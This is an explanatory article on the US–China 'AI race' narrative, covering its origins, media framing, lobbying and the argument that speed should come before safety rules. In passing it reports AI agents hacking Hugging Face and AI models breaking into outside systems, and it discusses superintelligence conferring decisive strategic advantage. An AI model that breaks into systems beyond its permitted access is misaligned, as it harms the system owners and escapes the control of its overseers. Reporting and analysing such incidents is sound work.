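# The US–China AI race: the narrative, and whether speed displaces rules

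## What an AI race means and where the idea came from

"US–China AI race" is a common name for the competition between the United States and China to develop and use artificial intelligence. Politicians, company executives and journalists often describe AI development as a contest that one of the two countries will win, a description known as the race narrative. Many of them also say that safety rules must wait, because a country that stops to write them will lose. The idea goes back to government documents from 2017 and 2021. It reached a far larger public after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and in September 2026 it was central to an American dispute over whether AI companies should slow down.

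People who talk about an AI race rarely say which one they mean. An air force that wants better drones, a company that hopes to build a machine more intelligent than any person, and a ministry that wants hospitals to use more software can all claim to be racing. The meaning of winning differs in each case, as do the consequences of going slowly.

### The vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition: some authors compare a model with the best of its day, others also consider whether it endangers public safety, others go by the computing power used to train it, and a few dismiss the term as hype. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, use the comparison with the best existing models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*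 (2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold. Under such a definition, a model can leave the frontier without changing, because better models are released. This works for talking about a race but is awkward for a law, because companies need to know in advance whether the law applies to them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, though some definitions are stricter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, while *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as AI that matches them at all cognitive tasks. These differences partly explain why some people say AGI has already arrived while others expect it in ten years. Superintelligence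 is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it may be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

Other terms come from the study of international relations and markets. In an arms race, states build up military power in response to each other. This is often driven by a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Both can end up less safe although neither wanted a fight. In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its standards because the others might. A government can stop this among its own companies by setting rules that bind them all. Rendall and colleagues point out that this is much harder across borders, where no authority stands above the competitors.

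It also matters whether a race is supposed to weaken rules or safety commitments. A rule is a requirement that a state can enforce. A safety commitment is a voluntary promise about testing, safeguards or pausing, made by a developer, meaning a company that trains frontier models. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, once promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that it broke the promise, and then it disbanded the team. No regulator could enforce the promise, because it was voluntary. Developers can drop a commitment quickly, whereas repealing a law takes votes, so evidence that competition weakens commitments is poor evidence that it weakens rules.

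### Three contests with one name

The term "arms race" fits military AI best, because the competitors are armed forces and the technology includes drones, cyber weapons and software that sifts intelligence. Winning would mean having forces that see and act faster than the enemy's. In 2021, the *Final Report Executive Summary* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a 15-member advisory panel set up by the US Congress, warned that American forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade. Such an advantage can shrink and grow again many times, so the race has no definite end.

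The race to AGI is a contest to build AGI first, based on the belief that the winner gains a lasting advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing to AGI if it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to get there before others. Such an actor will avoid slowing itself down, whether by law or by voluntary restraint, and will try to slow its rivals.

The prize in an AI race is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. The argument is roughly that AGI could automate most labour, including research. Large numbers of AGI systems working together would then speed up science and the economy, and economic and technological superiority would lead to military superiority. Some add that AI could improve AI in a feedback loop, the "intelligence explosion", so that a small lead could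 widen.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions underneath the case for racing to AGI:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
- Somebody else is racing already, or is likely to start.

The case for racing depends on each of these assumptions. If AGI is far off, there is less reason to hurry. If it gives no decisive advantage, the losers can catch up, and losing is no longer a catastrophe. If nobody else is trying to build it, there is little reason to rush. The paper disputes the second and fourth assumptions. The first has gained support. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and estimates of when AGI will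 arrive have since moved earlier.

The adoption race is a contest to spread AI through an economy, an army or foreign markets. Winning could mean higher productivity, or other countries relying on the winner's chips and models. Some of this is competition for market share, since a ministry in a third country that buys a Chinese system may not buy an American one. But much of it isn't zero-sum. For example, a hospital in Chengdu can get better at reading scans without harming a hospital in Ohio.

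Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a clearly defined goal state, which is why there is no GDP race. By that test, the competition over AI adoption is hardly a race, and the one over military AI is a race only loosely. The distinction affects how much harm a delay does. If the first country to build AGI takes everything, a rule that delays a country by three months might lose it the whole contest. If the contest is over adoption, three months of delay means roughly three months of lost sales, and a rule that makes products reliable could even speed up adoption. NSCAI made a similar point about government and military systems, arguing that if they routinely fail to work as designed, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them.

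### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 dispute

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), aims to build a "first-mover advantage". China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies and applications by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The numerical targets were for the core AI industry, which was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, with AI spreading through factories, medicine, cities, farming and defence. AGI is not among the goals for any of these dates. In the terms above, this was mostly a plan for an adoption race, including military uses.

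In the plan, the State Council also conceded that China was behind, lacking major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan called for ethical norms in some areas by 2020, and for the beginnings of AI law and the ability to assess the security of AI systems by 2025. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, written by some of the plan's translators, says the document is full of vague and grandiose ambitions, as such documents tend to be, but also contains real signals.

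American officials took the ambitions seriously. NSCAI approved its final report on 1 March 2021 and, as Inside Defense reported, framed most of its findings around competition with China. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, told Americans that their country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and must win the competition with China, which they also called a competition of values. In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, Klare (2021) described the panel's work more narrowly, as a drive to bring AI quickly into US military operations in a struggle with rivals, presumably China and Russia.

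Together, the Chinese plan and the American report look much like a security dilemma on paper. The plan called for urgency because the major developed countries were treating AI as a matter of competitiveness and national security. Four years later, the American report's chairs called for urgency because China aimed to pass the United States within a decade. This doesn't prove that either country would have held back if the other had, because both also had their own economic reasons to pursue AI.

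The commission was wary of the metaphor. Its summary says that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon", but it also speaks of winning. The commission wanted $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026 and a lead over China of at least two generations in chips. It rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in the American interest. It also asked for better testing, a public statement that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, similar commitments from Russia and China, and talks with competitors about AI in a crisis. Apart from the refusal of a weapons ban, neither the plan's goals nor the commission's summary proposes giving up safety rules for speed.

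OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Chinese plan had listed speech and image recognition among the country's strengths, but ChatGPT could write, code and converse, and politicians began to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which gave the race a specific goal.

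On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, which anyone could download. On DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed about as well in mathematics and coding as o1, then among OpenAI's strongest models. After that, it was hard to assume that the United States was years ahead. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to win the race.

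The argument intensified in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for coordination within the industry and between countries in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. President Donald Trump played down the calls for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote him from that week's press: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

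### Three claims inside the slogan

Trump asserts very little outright in his sentence, but listeners tend to hear three claims in a slogan like it, and one can accept any of them and reject the next. The descriptive claim is that the United States and China are racing. The causal claim is that the race leads companies and governments to weaken rules and safety commitments. The normative claim is that they are right to do so.

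Evidence for the descriptive claim has to concern a particular race. Chinese spending on factory robots shows an effort to adopt AI, but it is almost no evidence of a race to AGI. Signs of that race would include crash programmes, secrecy, tight control of technology and leaders who talk as if being first were decisive. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and control than in the nuclear arms race, and no obvious public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd if the United States is committed to racing. A well-kept secret Chinese programme, however, would look much the same from outside. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a more radical view, that the race between the countries began largely as a fiction and that the actual race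 to AGI is between companies, most of them American. If so, a rule that bound all American developers alike would not change their order, and the remaining worry would be China.

The claim that the race displaces rules is hard to test, because people who oppose a rule for other reasons also have an incentive to cite China. For example, OpenAI has cited the AGI race in arguing against restrictions on the use of copyrighted material, but those restrictions would cost it money whatever China did. Such statements are therefore weak evidence that the race is the cause. It would be much stronger evidence if a company or legislature was ready to adopt a safeguard and dropped it when a rival made a move. It would count against the claim if governments that believe they are in a race passed strong rules, or if safeguards were dropped because of their cost when no rival was close.

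Belief in a race can put speed ahead of rules even if there is no race. It may also start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start once the American narrative takes hold.

Observation can't settle the normative claim, but several facts are relevant: how much delay a given rule causes, how long the lead is, what a winner could do with AGI, and how much more likely a disaster becomes when developers hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and argue that a country's own conduct affects what its opponent does. They also separate national self-interest from morality. Racing might benefit the United States without benefiting the world, so the moral case also needs the premise that an American victory would be much better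 for everyone.

The answers fall into three main positions. Those who put speed first, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, think that the greatest risk of AI is a Chinese victory and that the United States should remove the rules that slow its developers. A second group, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, wants the United States to build a "healthy lead" and then give up part of it to make time for safety work. Opponents of racing, including Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Rendall, think that the race is itself a main source of the danger and that Washington should put safety and cooperation with Beijing ahead of being first.

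## How the press, industry and governments describe the race

American news outlets were describing AI as a competition well before ChatGPT. *Contending Frames*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, measured how often four "frames", or standard ways of telling the AI story, appeared in English-language US news from 2012 to 2020. The frames included "Competition" and "Economic Gold Rush". CSET researchers annotated 10,000 articles to learn how writers express the idea of competition, then used what they learned to build search queries for the count. In 2020 the Competition frame appeared about as often as the other three combined.

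CSET also found that the specialist outlets *Foreign Affairs* and *Defense One* became more varied in how they wrote about AI, while outlets for general readers converged on describing it as a competition. CSET suggests that foreign policy writers hardened their language between 2012 and 2015 and that this may have influenced everyone else. Another possible explanation is that China's 2017 plan gave ordinary reporters a contest to write about, and a count of phrases can't distinguish between the two. By March 2022, the phrase "new arms race" was familiar enough for Nguyen and Hekman (2022) to put it in quotation marks in the title of *A ‘New Arms Race’?*, which compares the *Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post*.

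More recent work seems to point the other way. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 8,924 articles about AI published by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. They had two language models state the moral of each article in a sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. The keywords for North American stories leaned towards "skepticism", "risk" and "greed". "Competitiveness" and "cooperation" were both less common there than in the other regions.

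The two results are compatible. CSET counted how often American writers used a frame, whereas Piper and Pearman compared regions and recorded each story's lesson rather than its topic. A reporter can assume there is a race and still end the story with a warning. "Competitiveness" in an Indian business paper might also refer to Indian software exporters rather than to the US and China.

Much of the caution in North American AI coverage reflected the negative tone of North American news in general. Piper and Pearman also examined 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI. In North American outlets, they estimated that AI stories had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 40.8% for the other articles. Elsewhere, the figure for AI stories was 12.8% to 14.7%. North American AI stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely than others to carry a cautionary moral, but this gap fell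 to 5.0 points after allowing for their negative tone. The two models used in the study agreed only moderately on which keywords were most common. The sample also ends before the release of DeepSeek's R1, so the study is a poor guide to American coverage since then.

Chinese state-aligned media have had a different tone. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2024 content analysis by Van Noort, who found national pride and optimism throughout their coverage of AI and almost no mention of risk.

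### What governments write

Strategy papers are a better guide than newspapers to how governments want others to see the contest. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, summarise a study of 34 such papers from China, the United States and the European Union. For each text, they asked whether one side's gain is another's loss, who takes part, what motivates the participants, and what the participants take AI to be. In an arms race, gains would be zero-sum, states would act as single units, security would be the motive, and AI would be seen as a weapon.

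The documents don't fit the description of an arms race well. The three powers wavered between zero-sum language and talk of shared gains, and they described networks of companies, ministries and universities. Their aims included economic growth and status as well as security. A Chinese text mentions AI weapons in the form of "killer bees", but all three powers mostly presented AI as a key technology for the whole economy, and seldom as a superintelligence. Schmid and her co-authors propose calling the contest a "geopolitical innovation race", in which rivals compete for technological supremacy while depending on each other. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a notice from the Darmstadt research group that led the study, adds that governments rarely use existing opportunities to cooperate.

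The government papers cited in the summary date from 2017 to 2021, so the finding describes official language before ChatGPT. In July 2025 the US and China published new AI plans within days of each other. The Loop's *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* describes these plans as attempts to set the agenda more than as immediate policy. It argues that Washington promoted freedom and innovation and sidelined global cooperation, but that both governments wanted to base the world's AI rules on their own political model. If so, the two governments are competing to write the rules, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rules are only a handicap.

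### One narrative, opposite policies

In Washington, politicians from both parties describe AI as a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives examples from a Senate hearing that May, where the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". In his farewell address in January 2025, President Joe Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and also warned of new threats unless safeguards were in place.

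Under Biden, the narrative was mainly an argument for export controls. If the first country to build AGI gains lasting dominance, it makes sense to slow the rival down, and advanced chips were the obvious chokepoint. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is hostile to the policy, describes how a general worry in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to China, leading to the controls of October 2022. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

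The race to AGI probably explains the later controls better than the first ones, which preceded ChatGPT by a month. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) describes the administration's concern about AGI as growing after ChatGPT appeared. The later controls included the diffusion rule, which limited access to American technology for countries around the world.

Donald Trump's officials kept the narrative but reversed much of the policy. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said DeepSeek's R1 had proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If the race is not to AGI, the case for denying China chips is weaker. The officials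 still talked about winning, but they now meant getting the world to adopt American technology rather than reaching AGI first. For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and by that definition selling chips abroad, even to China, can help America win.

Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change partly to technology executives who had reached the limits of what they could earn under the chip controls and looked for customers abroad. Nvidia, which makes most of the affected chips, called the controls "misguided" and argued that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world.

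Export controls are strict rules for American companies. The race narrative helped to produce them under Biden and became a reason to loosen them under Trump. The Wire China describes the zero-sum framing as central to both administrations. A politician's belief in the race is therefore a poor guide to whether they will want more rules or fewer.

A dispute in July 2026 split the industry in the same way. Executives of Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned Washington that Chinese firms were "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the American models' output. Some people in Washington talked of banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter opposing any such restriction. More than 100 companies signed it, but Anthropic did not. The letter called an open ecosystem vital to American leadership,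 according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026). Both camps appealed to the American lead, one to restrict Chinese access to American models and the other to keep open models legal.

### The narrative in lobbying

The Transformer article gives the fullest record of how companies have used the narrative. Its author based much of it on *When the chips are down*, a paper written with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. The paper traces the narrative through advertisements, congressional hearings and industry papers. The article gives examples but no count, so it shows that companies made the argument but not how often they made it compared with other arguments.

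Mark Zuckerberg invoked competition with China when he testified to the US Senate in 2018. The hearing followed a privacy scandal that had little to do with China, in which Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

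Defence contractors used the narrative to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, the company ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". A code printed below the slogan linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

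California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their representatives and said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". This is one of the clearest cases of the race being used to argue against a specific safety rule. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. Its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

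In its March 2025 submission to the White House on the coming AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. The company used competition with China to argue for policies as different as faster construction of data centres and freer use of copyrighted material for training, as well as for more government use of AI. Without these policies, it wrote, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI".

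By August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz had launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are political funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised over $100 million to back candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs, one for AI policy in California and another for state candidates who share its views.

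Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the idea of an arms race merges economic and national security goals, and so brings American AI companies the patronage of their own government and potentially of others.

### How much a speaker's interest matters

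If a company would cite China whether or not China was racing, doing so is almost no evidence that China is racing, though the company may still be right. Better evidence would be a statement that goes against the speaker's interests, or a fact that an outsider can check.

According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. An official who heard the claim came to believe that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The AI plan that China's State Council issued that year set no goal for AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, makes a broader claim, describing the narrative of a race to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".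 His claim is about who promotes the narrative. Judging whether the narrative is true would still require evidence from Chinese budgets and laboratories.

The critics have funders too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. The foundation works on global catastrophic risks, which gives it a reason to favour AI regulation. But it also funded CSET and the think tank RAND, which the article lists among the influences on Biden's China policy, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. The article's criticism of the thinking behind the export controls is therefore aimed at its own funder's grantees, so it deserves more trust than the attacks on Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, which don't reflect on the funder's grantees.

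Calls for restraint draw the same suspicion. An editorial in the Indian newspaper Mint cites analysts at PitchBook, a financial data company, who call the safety appeals of OpenAI and Anthropic "tactical market strategies". They argue that outside audits and slower development could shut out start-ups that can't afford to comply. Almost everyone in this debate benefits from the position they take, so motives alone can't show who is right.

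### The slowdown debate in three countries

The September 2026 argument over slowing AI down looked different from outside the United States. The contrasts are clear enough, though a handful of articles can't represent a country's press.

Both sides of the American debate over slowing AI development took the contest with China as given. Trump opposed a slowdown because the country might lose its lead. Axios reported that Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House, said Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety. He accepted the need for "guardrails" but called the loss of America's edge a "national security threat". Even Dario Amodei, who wanted a slowdown, said democracies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed.

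The *Global Times*, an English-language newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, treated this shared assumption as the problem. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying that Washington's concern with containing China risks pushing safety aside. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance.

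Unlike the coverage that Van Noort studied, this article discusses risk in detail. It lists four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, and it reports that an OpenAI model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability. All the dangerous systems it describes are American. The article presents China as developing and regulating AI in parallel, and it quotes an industry analyst as saying that the United States will not constrain its progress. Chen's sources reject the language of winners, but they also make the competitive claim that China is the more responsible power.

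The Indian articles are written from the perspective of a country outside the race. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down* for the *Business Standard*, asks whether the rest of the world will have a say if two powers set both the pace and the rules. She suggests that other countries could end up working within systems shaped by decisions they did not make. The Mint editorial describes China as racing to make its models "useful and cheap enough" to challenge the American companies, which is a race for adoption. It calls for the United States to lead in writing the rules and predicts that a democratic process would produce better ones.

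### Public opinion

News coverage of AI and public attitudes toward it seem to be correlated. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites European survey data that link differences in media framing to differences in how people see AI, although the link doesn't show which came first. In the United States, the historian Ferguson (2026) observes "growing public disquiet" about AI. He thinks people are anticipating harms, such as unemployment, that have not yet appeared and may never appear.

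Americans' worry about AI is weak evidence of whether they would choose speed or rules. A voter can fear losing a job to AI and still want to stay ahead of China. To measure the choice, a pollster has to ask whether people want safety rules even if development slows, or faster development even if the rules are weaker. Mentioning China in the question may change the answer, because it introduces the race narrative.

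## The case for putting speed first

Supporters of putting speed first mostly make their case in speeches, posts and interviews, a piece at a time. One of the fuller statements came from Vice President JD Vance in February 2025. As the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) records, he told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety. Put together with what Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and Donald Trump have said, the argument runs like this:

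1. AI will decide which countries are richest and strongest.
2. China is close behind the United States and would misuse a lead.
3. Rules slow down the country that obeys them, while its rival carries on.
4. The United States should therefore have few rules on AI, and those few should be national.

On the first premise, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Sacks has said that if the United States loses the AI race to China, it should not expect to remain "the number one country in the world". People who want strict rules often agree that the stakes are this high, but see that as a reason for care.

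The second premise is that China is close behind and would do harm if it took the lead. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that in June 2026 Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it. Dan Wang, writing in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, gives the same estimate and says the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity. But in clips that open Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Trump says that America is leading China "by a lot" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially". A lead that large would weaken the case for putting speed first, because the United States could adopt some rules and still stay ahead.

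On misuse, Andreessen (2023) called Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI" in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that Beijing sees AI as a tool of "authoritarian population control" and will export it through 5G networks, foreign loans and consumer apps. Vance told the Paris summit that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military power (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). These are abuses of AI that already exists. For example, Andreessen cited Chinese security cameras that recognise people in the street (Fortune, 2023). A better American chatbot wouldn't stop a foreign government from buying those cameras, so the example supports competing for foreign customers more than hurrying towards AGI.

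Vance supplied the third premise when he said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". OpenAI made the point more precisely when it asked the federal government to neutralise the "potential PRC benefit" from burdensome state laws, meaning the advantage China gains when a law binds only American companies. The OpenAI quotation comes from Woodhouse's hostile essay, *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*.

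Supporters of putting speed first leave some room for safety. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes Vance as saying that he did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". But he also said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). Trump conceded at the UN that every major technology "brings challenges", according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*, though he likened people who fear AI to those who had warned about global warming. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* quotes him as saying, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He rejected international control as a "globalist scheme" while his officials were discussing a channel with Beijing for AI concerns.

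Trump's version leaves the government plenty of power. Earlier that month he had called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and said that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, but in the same post he reminded AI companies of his administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power". The administration had already used such power in June, when the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan blog post on Freedom Bunker, reports that the company says it had about 90 minutes' warning. A government with few standing rules can therefore still issue sudden orders, and a developer may find these harder to live with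 than a rule it has had a year to prepare for.

### A race to AGI or a race for customers

Speed-first arguments come in two versions. Supporters of the AGI version expect AGI soon and want America to build it first. Supporters of the adoption version think AGI is distant or irrelevant and want the world to run on American technology. The two groups can make the same arguments about regulation, but they favor nearly opposite policies on chips.

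The clearest official statement of the AGI version is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). It calls on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The commission defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which many writers would call superintelligence. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover".

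The commission specifically recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give the project's supplies a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. These measures would speed up the project through funding and priority without repealing any safety rule, so a person can support the whole recommendation and still want developers to test their models.

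The commission also wanted tougher export controls, with more experts and enforcement agents at the Commerce Department and a task force to limit China's access to advanced technology. This fits its goal, since every advanced chip sold to China could help a rival reach AGI first. In its 2026 report, the commission credited export controls with most of the remaining gap in computing power, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. The commission also found that Chinese companies were getting round the controls by remotely using Nvidia chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

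Sacks is the best-known defender of the adoption version, and according to Woodhouse he would let Nvidia sell China all but its latest generation of chips. There is a serious argument for such sales in what Kyle Chan, a China technology specialist at Brookings, says about US export controls. He says they are slowing Chinese developers now but also give Beijing a strong incentive to build a chip industry that needs nothing from America. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, goes further and doubts that it matters who gets there first.

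Woodhouse thinks Sacks contradicts himself by warning of a Chinese victory while arguing for chip sales to China. The two positions are consistent if winning means winning customers. But Sacks also measures the lead by how many months separate the two countries' best models, which is a measure for a race to AGI. And in November 2026 he warned that future regulators could become "infinitely more powerful" because "we're talking about superintelligence here". If superintelligence is close enough to make an American regulator that dangerous, then selling chips to China is dangerous too.

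Other speed-first speakers don't fit neatly into either version. Vance promised that the most powerful AI systems would run on chips designed and made in America, and that America would be the "partner of choice" for other countries. Trump told the UN that US documents would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but he was renaming the whole field, not predicting when AGI will come. Andreessen dismisses the idea of killer AI and expects people to go on owning and controlling the technology. He wants developers to build as fast as they can and to share open-source AI without barriers, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*. Chinese developers can download open models too, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks a lead of a few months will settle everything.

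His business partner Ben Horowitz sees openness as a way to win. In *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026), published by their investment firm, a16z, he argues that a model's weights (the numbers set during training) carry values that will shape how billions of devices present subjects such as Tiananmen Square. In his view, the Biden administration's preference for closed models handed influence to China because DeepSeek's models were free to use.

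The best argument that delay matters in an adoption race, even though such a race has no finish line, is that customers find it hard to switch suppliers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, compares them with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress's 2012 warning because it was cheap and it worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions. If AI is similar, a country that loses a customer in one slow year may not win it back for a decade.

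But the committee says American firms use Chinese models because they cost less, are easy to customise and perform near the frontier, and because there is no competitive American open-weight model. Little of this has to do with safety rules. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who spoke alongside Chan, says companies privately admit to using Chinese models because these cost about 5% as much as American ones. Dropping a testing requirement would do little to close that gap.

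The AGI version of the race argument gives a better reason to hurry, but also the best reason to test carefully, because an accident with a system that outthinks everyone would be far worse than one with a customer service chatbot.

### Small firms, early standards and censors

Many supporters also object to AI rules for reasons that don't depend on China. The most familiar is that states write their own laws, so a company that sells software across the country may have to learn and follow dozens of them. The legal work costs a start-up almost as much as it costs Google. Andreessen's firm, a16z, calls harmful government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Vance made the same point about the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, saying that small firms faced endless compliance costs and that some had blocked European users.

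The GDPR is an odd example here because it is a single law for the whole EU, and it shows that a uniform rule can also burden small firms. The patchwork of state laws is a good argument for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but Congress could preempt the states with a strict national standard as easily as with a weak one. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms, or write rules only for the most powerful models, which few start-ups can afford to train.

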